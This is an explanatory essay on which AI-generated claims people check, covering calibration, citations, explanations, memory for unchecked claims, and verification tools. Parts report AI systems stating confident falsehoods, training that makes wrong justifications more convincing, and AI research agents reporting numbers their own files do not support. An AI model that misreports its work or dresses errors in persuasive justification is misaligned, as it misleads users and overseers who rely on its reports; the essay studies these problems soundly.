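Better calibration makes confident errors rarer but doesn't remove them. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 1,000 claims and is 99% sure of 900 and 80% sure of the other 100. On average, nine of the confident claims and 20 of the doubtful ones are false. Checking all 100 doubtful claims is a good way to find errors, but it misses the nine confident ones, which are almost a third of the total, and important conclusions could depend on some of them.

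Sánchez describes a case in which confident errors appeared next to reliable facts. While helping to prepare the audit paper, Fable 5 gave several responses that combined accurate tables of results with three unsupported claims about the study, including that the paper had no test of questions requiring many steps. The false claims didn't differ noticeably from the true ones in tone or confidence. Sánchez noticed inconsistencies in the account of the study's design and checked the documents, but a reader who didn't know the study would have had far fewer clues that something was wrong. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

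### Hedging everything

Developers could avoid confident errors by making their models more cautious. Warren and colleagues suggest that conservative indicators may be preferable, because people see following bad advice as worse than ignoring good advice. That seems reasonable for a drug dose. But if the chatbot adds "please confirm with the manufacturer" to all 40 claims about the lifts, the warnings don't help the charity decide which claims to check first.

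Withholding doubtful answers has a drawback too, because some of them are correct. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* gives an example in which a model has to discard more than half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%. Highlighting uncertain passages has a similar drawback. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which it made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject correct ones.

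If a model understates its confidence but keeps its percentages in the same order, a reader can still start by checking the lowest. But if it gives each of the 40 claims around 70% when nearly all are true, the charity will expect about 12 to be false and may not try to check any of them. When readers in Mei and colleagues' study doubted a whole section, they rarely wanted to check it claim by claim.

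## Do citations and explanations help people check the right claims?

A confidence score comes from the same model as the answer, but a citation can lead readers to evidence outside the model, which makes checking faster. Suppose the charity needs 15 minutes to find lift A's service price on its own, but only three if the chatbot links to the right page. With time valued at £1 a minute, the check is then worth a net £537 instead of £525.

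A citation can also make an answer look already checked. If the link reassures the charity enough that it skips the check, it gives up a check worth £525. The link saves only £12 when the charity follows it, so it does more harm than good if it makes the charity even 3% less likely to check. The benefit of a link is larger relative to this risk when less is at stake. For example, a link that cuts the cost of checking the manufacturer's date from £5 to £1 nearly doubles the value of that check, from £4.50 to £8.50.

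### Trusting a citation without looking at it

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, shown as numbers that displayed a web address when hovered over. Some participants got relevant addresses, while others got random ones taken from other people's questions.

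People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though they trusted answers with relevant citations more than those with random ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. People hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%). When they hovered over a random citation, their trust averaged 7.55, about the same as for answers without citations (7.73). Seeing the address of an irrelevant citation seems to have cancelled the trust it added.

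People who looked also tended to trust the answer less, but this doesn't show that looking reduced their trust, since they may have looked because they were already doubtful. Hovering is a very weak check. It can expose a link to a page on the wrong subject, but if the chatbot misquotes lift A's price and cites the manufacturer's website, the address will look fine.

Among the six news chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested, those that cited sources more often weren't clearly more accurate. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often but came third in accuracy, while GPT-5 came second in citations and fifth in accuracy. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a relationship, and the comparison doesn't show whether a given chatbot's cited claims are more likely to be right than its uncited ones, which might justify trusting them more.

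### How often people follow links

AI search answers usually include citations, and few of those citations are made up. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) collected 2,848 answers from four AI search engines and found citations in 91% of them, with an average of nine in the answers that had any. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) puts the share of made-up citations at 1 to 2%.

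In everyday searching, people rarely open the sources cited in AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses browsing data from 900 US adults in March 2025. According to PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users*, they clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there wasn't. PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* reports that Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative. Searches that produce a summary may also be ones that need fewer clicks.

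Google recently began telling websites how often people click on them when they appear in its AI answers. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, reports that at ten sites the rate was less than half that of ordinary search. But Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, notes that some other sites report equal or higher rates. Because these figures measure clicks on a particular site, they don't show how many readers open any source at all.

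Jarboe (2026), in *AI Overview Click Data Reveals Unexpected User Behavior Patterns For Marketers*, cites much higher figures from the survey company GWI, which reports that 50% of daily users of Google's summaries and 14% of occasional users click sources. These figures could be compatible with Pew's 1% if GWI counted people who ever click and Pew counted visits. Pew's figure is more relevant to checking because it is closer to how often someone who has just read an answer opens a source.

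People may click few references even when asked to judge an answer's accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) told 12 students to study answers from nine chatbots and evaluate their accuracy, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, at about 12%. The students were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

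People might open the source more often when an answer expresses doubt. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park) reports a pilot in which people opened the source 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it didn't. But only six people took part. The published totals also imply that people who never opened the source accepted the answer much more often when the source was irrelevant, even though they couldn't have known that it was.

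### Sources and explanations when the AI is wrong

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of sources and explanations. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each AI answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web, and they weren't told whether they had answered correctly.

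| How often people agreed with the AI | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| AI wrong | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

The first column looks odd because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Adding only sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

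The best combination depends on how often the AI is right. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw sources alone. But if the AI was right more than about 57% of the time, as current models usually are, people with these rates of agreement would get more answers right overall with both sources and explanations. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious.

Participants opened a source for about a quarter of the answers that included sources, and 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Since people chose whether to open the links, the sources may not explain the whole difference. Most people who opened a source still got the question wrong, even though the sources were relevant and mostly accurate. The researchers had picked three links at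 random from a longer list, so some of the links may not have contained the fact people needed.

Sources can be very helpful when they lead people to check the right premise. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. One participant had to work out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and the whole calculation depended on it. The participant first accepted the answer, then opened the sources and noticed the mistake.

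### When an explanation contradicts itself

Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People still agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. The researchers found these contradictions in the AI's text and didn't assign them at random, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

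Still, a reader who finds a contradiction knows where to look, because at least one of the conflicting statements must be false. Suppose a table in the charity's answer lists lift A's plan at £3,000, but the answer later describes it as more expensive than B's, which costs £4,000. If each statement about A had an independent 3% chance of being false, each now has about a 51% chance. The charity doesn't know which is wrong, but it can look for the error in two claims instead of 40. In the Brazil example, a reader who looks up the two populations and finds them correct can conclude that the answer is wrong.

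An answer with no explanation can't contradict itself in this way. An explanation can give readers a reason to believe an error, but it also gives them a chance to catch it by comparing the parts of the response. This comparison won't reveal the error if the explanation is consistent but false.

### Full documents, passages or explanations?

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to help people judge answers that an AI had extracted from a document. Their 162 participants reviewed 15 answers to questions about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were plausible but false ones that the researchers had asked the AI to write. One group could read the full article, another saw three passages that a search program had matched to the answer, and the third saw an AI-written explanation.

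| | Full article | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The estimates follow from the two rows above them if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Both aids saved time, and the differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance. But people with explanations missed far more errors, which they offset in the overall score by accepting nearly every right answer.

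The researchers told the AI to justify each answer, right or wrong, though it sometimes argued against a wrong one. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. People therefore mistook what was mostly a defence of the answer for an independent check. An explanation that gave the case both for and against the answer might do less harm.

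People with passages caught the most errors but also rejected more right answers than the other groups. Three paragraphs may not have contained everything needed to confirm an answer, and people may have rejected what they couldn't confirm. These wrong rejections matter less if people open the full document before acting on them. The charity could quickly check the price against a passage from the service contract, as long as it didn't reject lift A just because the passage left something out.

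Some tools, such as Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, already show a supporting excerpt when someone clicks a citation. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) used logs of about 259,000 queries and found that users engaged more with citations as they gained experience. Fewer than 10% of users made ten or more queries, so the experienced users may have been unusually interested in the evidence.

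### Evidence on the same page

People look at evidence much more often when doing so takes almost no effort. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate the energy used to build it. For each claim, participants could click to open two evidence documents beside the verdict, and then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

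Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. The share who always opened both was 83% among those who saw only the verdict and the AI's level of certainty, but 55 to 57% among those who also got an explanation in words. The explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading, but they had no clear effect on how often people used the AI's verdict. Overall, people used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong.

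This result is better than the one in Kim's experiment, but the two aren't directly comparable. Every participant had access to the evidence, so the study can't show how much having it improved their decisions. Participants also didn't have to do the extra research they chose, whereas the charity would. In early trials, people concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task to make participants judge the AI's verdict. Paid participants whose whole task is to assess a verdict are likely to open more documents than someone reading a chatbot's answer at work.

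People who open a document may also misjudge it. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign of reliability. People could similarly trust an outdated price because it is precise.

### Measuring whether a justification helps

Overall accuracy can hide the harm that explanations do, especially when errors are rare. Suppose only 2% of the answers in the Irons experiment had been wrong and people had behaved in the same way. People given full articles would have judged about 91% of answers correctly. People given explanations would have judged about 97% correctly, but they would have missed three in five of the wrong answers.

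Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing*, propose a measure that avoids this problem. They call it error verifiability, meaning how well a justification lets readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers first judge answers without the justification, which sorts them into four groups:

- right answers that readers recognised as right
- right answers that readers took to be wrong
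- wrong answers that readers recognised as wrong
- wrong answers that readers took to be right

Readers then judge answers shown with the justification. Their score, from 0 to 1, is the share of answers they judge correctly in each group, averaged over the four groups. Someone who accepts every answer gets 100% in the first two groups and 0% in the other two, so they score 0.5 however accurate the AI is.

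By this measure, better models don't necessarily give better justifications. Chatbot training raised one small model's accuracy on school maths by 56 percentage points, but verifiability changed little. The most accurate of seven models tended to have some of the lowest verifiability scores. During a stage of training that taught a model to write answers people prefer, the share of the hardest-to-spot wrong answers that readers caught with the justification fell from 72% to 60%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this training made every justification more fluent and so removed clues to the errors.

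Adding new information to justifications helped, but rewriting them in a simpler or more structured style had no reliable benefit. Adding expressions of doubt to the answers the model was least sure of worked no better than adding them to every answer. On maths questions, a model compared the answer with several alternatives and rewrote the justification to point out where they disagreed. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08, from starting scores of 0.73 to 0.78, but didn't reliably help with factual questions. For those, having a stronger model check each claim in the justification and mark the doubtful ones in the text raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09.

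The gains are modest, and the readers in these tests were AI models. The researchers also had 19 students judge 40 maths answers, and the AI readers' judgments agreed moderately well with theirs. The students judged 84% correctly without a justification and 81% with one. But this test didn't include the rewritten versions, so nobody knows how much those would help people.

### Conclusions without a source

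These experiments can't show whether citations are attached to the claims that matter, because Ding and Kim attached links to whole answers and the others supplied evidence for one answer or claim at a time. But there is reason to expect a mismatch, since a chatbot can cite a source for a claim only if a page states it. Many pages may give the year lift A's manufacturer started, while the current price of its service plan may appear only in a written quote. The chatbot could then easily cite a source for the year but not for the price.

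A conclusion is often even harder to cite, because no published source may state it. Citations can support each fact behind a conclusion without supporting the conclusion itself. In one version of the Brazil answer, the links led to pages about the populations of Brazil and South America. Someone could confirm both figures and still accept a wrong conclusion if they didn't do the division.

This may partly explain why the choice of aid mattered more for some answers in the Irons experiment. For simple answers, such as where a study took place, people were about equally accurate with all three aids. For answers that combined several points, such as the threats to an animal, people with the full article were more accurate than those with explanations. The researchers made this comparison after seeing their main results, so it needs a proper test.

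A missing citation can be a useful warning. In Kim's experiment, 29 people said they rejected an answer because it had no sources. Rejecting an uncited claim makes sense when some page should state it, such as a price. But readers who distrust every uncited sentence will also distrust sound inferences, and they won't notice assumptions the answer doesn't state.

Suppose the chatbot cites both service prices and concludes that lift A is cheaper to run. Each price has a 3% chance of being wrong, and there is a 15% chance that the plans don't cover the same repairs. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one problem is 20%. Opening both links and confirming the prices lowers it only to 15%. To deal with the remaining risk, the charity has to ask both companies whether their plans include parts, and none of the links in the answer would lead it to ask that.

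## Do people remember which claims came from an AI and were never checked?

A claim can start to matter days after someone reads it. Suppose the volunteer comparing the lifts reads in the charity's chatbot on Monday that lift A takes two weeks to install. Nothing depends on this yet, so she sensibly leaves it unchecked and writes "Installation: two weeks" in her notes. On Friday, a dance school asks to hire the hall, starting three weeks after the work begins. The committee reads the notes and accepts. If installation really takes six weeks, the charity will have to cancel the booking, at a cost of £3,000.

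Suppose the figure has a 3% chance of being wrong, and a £5 phone call would catch an error 90% of the time. The call would have wasted £5 on Monday, but by Friday it is worth £76 (0.03 × 0.9 × £3,000 − £5). If the committee believes the volunteer already made such a call, though, it will put the chance of an error at about 0.3% and value a second call at only about £3. Postponing a check until it matters, as some of Visani Scozzi's academics did, works only if people remember they still have to do it.

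### How people work out where a memory came from

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the standard theory of how people trace a memory to its origin. Johnson and Mitchell summarise it for general readers in an encyclopedia article, also titled *Source Monitoring*. According to the theory, people infer a memory's source from what it contains, such as sights and sounds, time and place, feelings, and traces of the thinking they did at the time. They have to infer it because a memory doesn't normally come with a label such as "I read this" or "I imagined this". Memories of real events tend to have more sensory detail, while memories of imagined events tend to have more traces of mental effort. However, some dreams are more vivid than some waking events.

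Most of these inferences are quick and automatic. People can also reason more slowly. For example, they may seem to remember seeing Frank at a party, then recall that he was out of town that day. They take more care when a mistake would have serious consequences. This could help the committee, but only if someone wonders where the figure came from and still remembers something about it.

People also use what they know about the world. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. An installation time is the kind of detail a manufacturer's brochure would contain, so the committee might assume it came from one.

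Working with a chatbot probably weakens several of these cues. A phone call to the manufacturer, a leaflet and a visit to a showroom leave very different memories, but a chatbot delivers everything in the same window and in much the same style. It also does the searching, so the user has no memory of moving from site to site. The memory of mental effort may even mislead. Someone who shortens or rephrases an AI's sentence has thought about it, and may later take that as a sign that the content was their own.

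### Whose idea was it?

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can tell their own contributions from a chatbot's. They gave 184 adults in the US and UK eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. Participants produced five ideas for each, in a few keywords, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They had a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. When they used it for ideas, they could paste in its words and delete some of them but couldn't type their own, so those ideas came from the AI.

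About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI, and how sure they were. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory of the first.

| Idea from | Sentence from | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence | Confidence about the idea (0–100) |
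|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85 |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80 |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 79 |

Participants were worst at remembering where an idea came from when the chatbot had supplied it and they had written the sentence about it themselves. They were right only 37.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, so they often mistook the AI's ideas for their own.

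Zindulka and colleagues conclude that people remember sources better if they use AI for every step or for none. Guessing could produce a similar pattern, though. The test showed the sentence but not the original keywords, and 58% of participants said that writing style or similar clues helped them decide. Someone who had forgotten the source of an idea might assume that it came from whoever seemed to have written the sentence, which is right only when the idea and the sentence have the same source. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that people remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognised and 62% of the sentences, and guessed the rest. The model analyses ideas and sentences separately, so it can't show how often people inferred one source from the other.

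Participants had little sense of when they were wrong. They overestimated their overall accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. For AI ideas they had written up themselves, their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 and was about the same whether they were right or wrong. A colleague's certainty that they came up with an idea may therefore be very weak evidence that they did.

Such mistakes could affect what people check because, as the researchers point out, someone who takes AI content for their own may trust a document more than it deserves. But the task involved suggestions for solving problems, not facts. The volunteer is unlikely to think she made up the installation time. She is more likely to forget whether it came from the chatbot, the brochure or the manufacturer's sales desk.

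### A chatbot or an encyclopedia?

An experiment by Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), *Who—or What—Told You?*, comes closer to this situation. It tested whether people spontaneously register that information came from an AI. The 101 German-speaking participants imagined that they were preparing for a pub quiz and read 84 trivia statements, each in a mock screenshot of one of six websites. Three sites carried AI-written content, as ChatGPT does, and three carried human-written content, as Wikipedia does. In a surprise test afterwards, participants saw these statements and 42 new ones, and said whether each was new or which site it had come from.

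The "Who Said What?" method uses people's mistakes to infer what they remember about a source. Suppose someone read on ChatGPT that volleyball was invented in Massachusetts. If they have forgotten the site but remember that it was an AI, they may wrongly answer "Gemini" but won't answer "Wikipedia". If they have forgotten that too, their wrong answers will include both AI and non-AI sites. The researchers used a statistical model to separate memory for the type of source from lucky guesses.

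Participants recognised the statements well, with an estimated detection rate of 0.79. But when they had forgotten which site a statement came from, their estimated chance of remembering that its source was an AI was 0.00, compared with 0.12 for a human source. These estimates are too imprecise to show that people remember human sources better. Participants hardly remembered the individual websites either (0.01 for AI sites and 0.05 for human ones), and Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have ignored the sources altogether. People preparing for a quiz have little reason to care where a fact comes from, and neither does someone reading a detail that doesn't matter yet.

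Even when a text is explicitly labelled as AI-written, readers often don't register the label. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026), 774 adults in Germany read a short text about nutrition. About half of them got a version with a note directly below the text saying that ChatGPT had written it. Shortly afterwards, only 41.5% of this group could name ChatGPT as the source. The note also made no difference to how trustworthy people found the text. Some may have seen the note and forgotten it within minutes, but either way most of the group already didn't know the source, so they couldn't forget it over the following week.

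Participants in the memory-gap experiment did much better, probably in part because they had used the chatbot themselves. The volunteer is in the same position on Monday, but the rest of the committee only read her notes and never had any memory of the chatbot.

### When people know that the source was an AI

Even if the committee remembers that the figure came from a chatbot, and somebody adds that chatbots make mistakes, the figure may still influence the decision. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested whether warnings about AI reduce the influence of a misleading article, in two experiments with a total of 1,223 US adults. ChatGPT had produced most of the article, which argued that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Some participants read that ChatGPT was the author and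 others that it was a man called Alex Kennedy, and the researchers repeated this to make sure it registered. After a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated how much they agreed with statements about the policy.

The article influenced people about equally under either name. In both experiments, a passage explaining beforehand that AI can be biased and invent facts lowered people's trust in AI-generated information in general but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. ChatGPT's own disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", had no detectable effect on that trust or on the article's influence.

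In the second experiment, some people also read a correction after the article, with a notice that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and a summary of criticisms of the policy. The correction reduced the article's influence, but only people who received both the warning and the correction ended up with views the researchers couldn't distinguish from those of people who had never read the misleading arguments.

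The case against warnings isn't conclusive. In the second experiment the warning seemed to reduce the article's influence slightly, though this could be chance (*p* = 0.07), and its effect wasn't significantly smaller than the correction's. Spearing and colleagues suggest that warned readers were more sceptical but didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. The committee has the same difficulty, since it can't learn how long a lift takes to install from a general warning about chatbots, though it could from the phone call. The experiments don't show whether a warning would have led people to make such a check, because participants had only the article and what the researchers gave them.

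### Checked or unchecked?

All these studies are about where information came from. Zindulka and colleagues asked people to distinguish an AI's work from their own, and Metzger and colleagues asked them to distinguish AI sources from human ones. But the committee needs to know whether anyone checked the installation time, and the source doesn't settle that. The volunteer could have confirmed a chatbot's figure, or copied one from an old brochure without confirming it. Remembering that a claim came from an AI is useful mainly as a hint that it may still need checking.

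No one seems to have published an experiment testing whether AI users remember, days later, which of an AI's claims they had checked. The nearest test is in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* (Nadarevic and Bell, 2024), where 208 people read 60 claims about invented products, such as a jam made of fruit cooked without additives. They were told to imagine that a consumer institute had tested the claims. A green badge marked a claim as true and a red badge marked it as false. Twelve claims had no badge, which meant nobody had checked them.

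In a memory test later in the same session, participants who recognised a claim that had been checked as "true" or "false" remembered its status 57 to 66% of the time, after the researchers corrected for guessing. For unchecked claims, the figure was 26% in the group that saw mostly true claims and 36% in the group that saw mostly false ones. Participants who had forgotten a claim's status usually guessed that it had been checked. These estimates imply that people would mistake a recognised unchecked claim for a checked one 42 to 48% of the time.

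This fits the idea that people infer a source from what they remember, since a missing badge leaves little to remember. However, 80% of the claims had been checked, so "checked" was a sensible guess. A chatbot user who knows they check three claims in 40 should guess "unchecked", but one who believes they always verify AI answers, as many of Ryser's respondents did, would presumably guess "checked".

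The participants also hadn't checked anything themselves. The volunteer might well remember ringing the manufacturer, because a phone call is distinctive. If she doesn't remember ringing, she could reasonably conclude that she never did. The other committee members can't reason this way, since they wouldn't remember her call even if she had made it.

Guesses can also depend on how plausible a claim sounds. Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, found that when people had forgotten whether a statement was labelled true or false, they guessed based on its plausibility. Every statement in that experiment had a label, so it doesn't show what people do with unchecked claims. But if the same tendency applies, people who don't check an error because it looks plausible would later tend to assume that it had passed a check.

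People may also forget why they skipped a check. *Is Truth Important by Default?*, by Ford and Nieznański, reports an experiment in which 82 students remembered whether a statement was true better than whether it was important. The volunteer may therefore forget that she dismissed the installation time as a minor detail.

A few days' delay probably makes all of this worse. Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) report in *Timing matters when correcting fake news* that corrections fade quickly from memory. Nadarevic and Fazio found in *The timing of fact-checking feedback and its consequences for underlying memory processes* that people remembered a fact-check's result better when it came after the statement than before it. People normally check a claim after reading it, so this timing may help them remember the checks they make, but it doesn't help with the claims they skip.

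If the committee isn't sure whether anyone checked the installation time, and has no written note to settle the question, it does better to assume that nobody did. Ringing the manufacturer a second time would cost £5, whereas wrongly assuming that someone had already rung would mean missing a call worth £76.

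## Which tools and habits improve the choice of what to check?

If the volunteer had written "chatbot, not checked" beside the installation time, the committee would have known to ring the manufacturer. A note like that records a decision about what to check but doesn't help anyone make it. Several new tools are designed to help people decide, either by pointing them to doubtful claims or by leaving fewer claims to check.

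### Ranking claims by doubt

After watching readers choose between claims, Mei and colleagues built U-Lens, a tool that highlights doubtful passages in a chatbot's answer and lists them beside the text, most doubtful first. Clicking a passage opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests a next step, such as a web search.

To rank individual claims, the tool uses signals recorded while the model writes. The researchers fitted a formula to 7,059 passages that GPT-5.4, with web access, had labelled as supported or unsupported. The formula estimates the probability *P* that a passage is supported, and the passage's score is

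*S* = 1 − *P*.

U-Lens estimates *p* in the formula for the value of a check, but it doesn't account for the stakes. It would rank the odd-looking date above lift A's service price because it has no information about what the charity is deciding.

In the trial, 18 regular AI users reviewed two AI-written texts before passing them to an imaginary teammate, with exactly five checks for each text. They used U-Lens for one text, and for the other they saw a label of low, medium or high support on every sentence. The same formula produced the U-Lens scores and the labels, so the trial tested how U-Lens presents doubt more than how good its scores are.

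| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on claims with no error (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgments about the checked claims | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Total time | 28.8 min | 22.3 min |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

The difference in correct judgments could be due to chance, but the other differences were statistically significant. Some of these averages are possible with 16 participants but not with 18, so the analysis may have left two people out.

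Nearly every check with U-Lens landed on an error, which was possible only because the texts contained many errors. A small open model had written the texts, and the researchers had avoided any that were nearly flawless. In a memo with 50 claims and one error, at least four of any five checks would land on correct claims, however good the ranking.

The trial also counts a check on a correct claim as wasted, but such a check may be useful. Confirming the service price is well worth the charity's time, even though the price is probably right.

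U-Lens may be most useful for errors that look ordinary. Thirteen of the 18 participants said it had pointed out details they would normally have assumed were right, such as a birthplace. But some paid less attention to the text it left unmarked. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another, when not in a hurry, spent extra time looking for problems the tool had missed.

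### When an AI helps with the judgment

An AI can also help people judge a claim once they have picked it. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model was lying. They chose types of questions that both people and AI often get wrong. At least three people answered each question, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

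The researchers compared unaided judgments with judgments made with two kinds of AI help. In one, Anthropic's Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into parts, answered those where its confidence was high and left the rest to the person.

| Share of questions people got right | Several possible answers | Question split into parts |
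|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Questions the AI got right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |

Splitting the question raised overall accuracy by two points, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. Offering several answers reduced corrections slightly more than splitting did, and it didn't improve overall accuracy.

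In the split version, Gemini's confidence determined which parts a person had to work on. On one set of questions about world cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left the person nothing to answer. People could edit its answers but mostly reviewed them, so a confident mistake looked like finished work.

Seeing the right answer didn't help much either. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about lying and 16% on questions from emotional conversations. Random guessing would have been right at least a third of the time. Sonnet's top answer wasn't marked, so people must have found the wrong answers more convincing.

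Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove that the help caused the drop. They also sorted questions by the answers Sonnet and Gemini gave on their own, which could differ from the advice people saw. They suggest asking people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's, or giving them evidence without a verdict. An earlier study they cite found that people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw only the evidence. This fits the experiment by Irons and colleagues, where passages had an advantage over explanations.

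### Leaving fewer claims to check

A program can also confirm some claims so that people don't have to. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) built one to check papers by AI research agents, which run experiments and report the results. They first examined 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 211 were results, and they could trace all but 53 of those to the right place in the agent's files.

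Of these 53 numbers, 47 did appear in the files, but for a different experiment, model or statistic. In one paper, the number reported as the proposed method's error was a standard deviation from another run. Searching the files for the number doesn't catch such errors. A simple search accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

The program therefore compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It also tries ten slightly different numbers, such as 0.4573 in place of 0.4583, and certifies the original only if none of them fits as well. For example, one paper reported an entropy of 0.8749, and the files listed 0.87487 as "half_chain_entropy_bits", so the program certified it. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the program left the claim for a person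 to check.

The program is deliberately cautious. It certified about 23% of claims, and in the hand-checked sample, 78 of the 85 it certified (92%) were traceable. Most of the claims it didn't certify were traceable too, so readers should treat them as unchecked, not as false. A language model given the same evidence recognised nearly all the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven. On claims the researchers hadn't used for tuning, both accepted the same 52 numbers, and 51 of those were traceable.

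At 23%, a reader with 50 numbers to check would still have 38 or 39 left. The saving also varies a lot with the AI. Across 99 papers, the program certified 76% of the numbers from OpenAI's agent astra-6, but only 8 to 17% from each of seven other agents. The researchers found no sign that the program was better at reading astra-6's files, so the gap is probably due to how well each agent's numbers match its own records.

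Certification also doesn't settle whether to check a claim that a decision depends on. Seven of the 85 certified numbers, about 8%, were unsupported. That is far above the 1 in 1,200 chance of error at which the charity should check the service price. More accurate agents would presumably leave fewer errors among the certified numbers, but even a correctly certified number only matches the agent's files, and the experiment behind it could still be flawed.

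### One theorem instead of 17 million lines

People can avoid far more checking in mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that software checks every step of a formal proof, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write such proofs. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof has about 17 million lines, which would take someone more than six months to read at one line a second without sleeping.

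People can know that the hypothesis is true without reading the proof. Software can confirm that the proof establishes the theorem stated in the code, so people only have to confirm that this theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did both within a day. They wrote a file containing just the statement of the hypothesis, using only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement exactly, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

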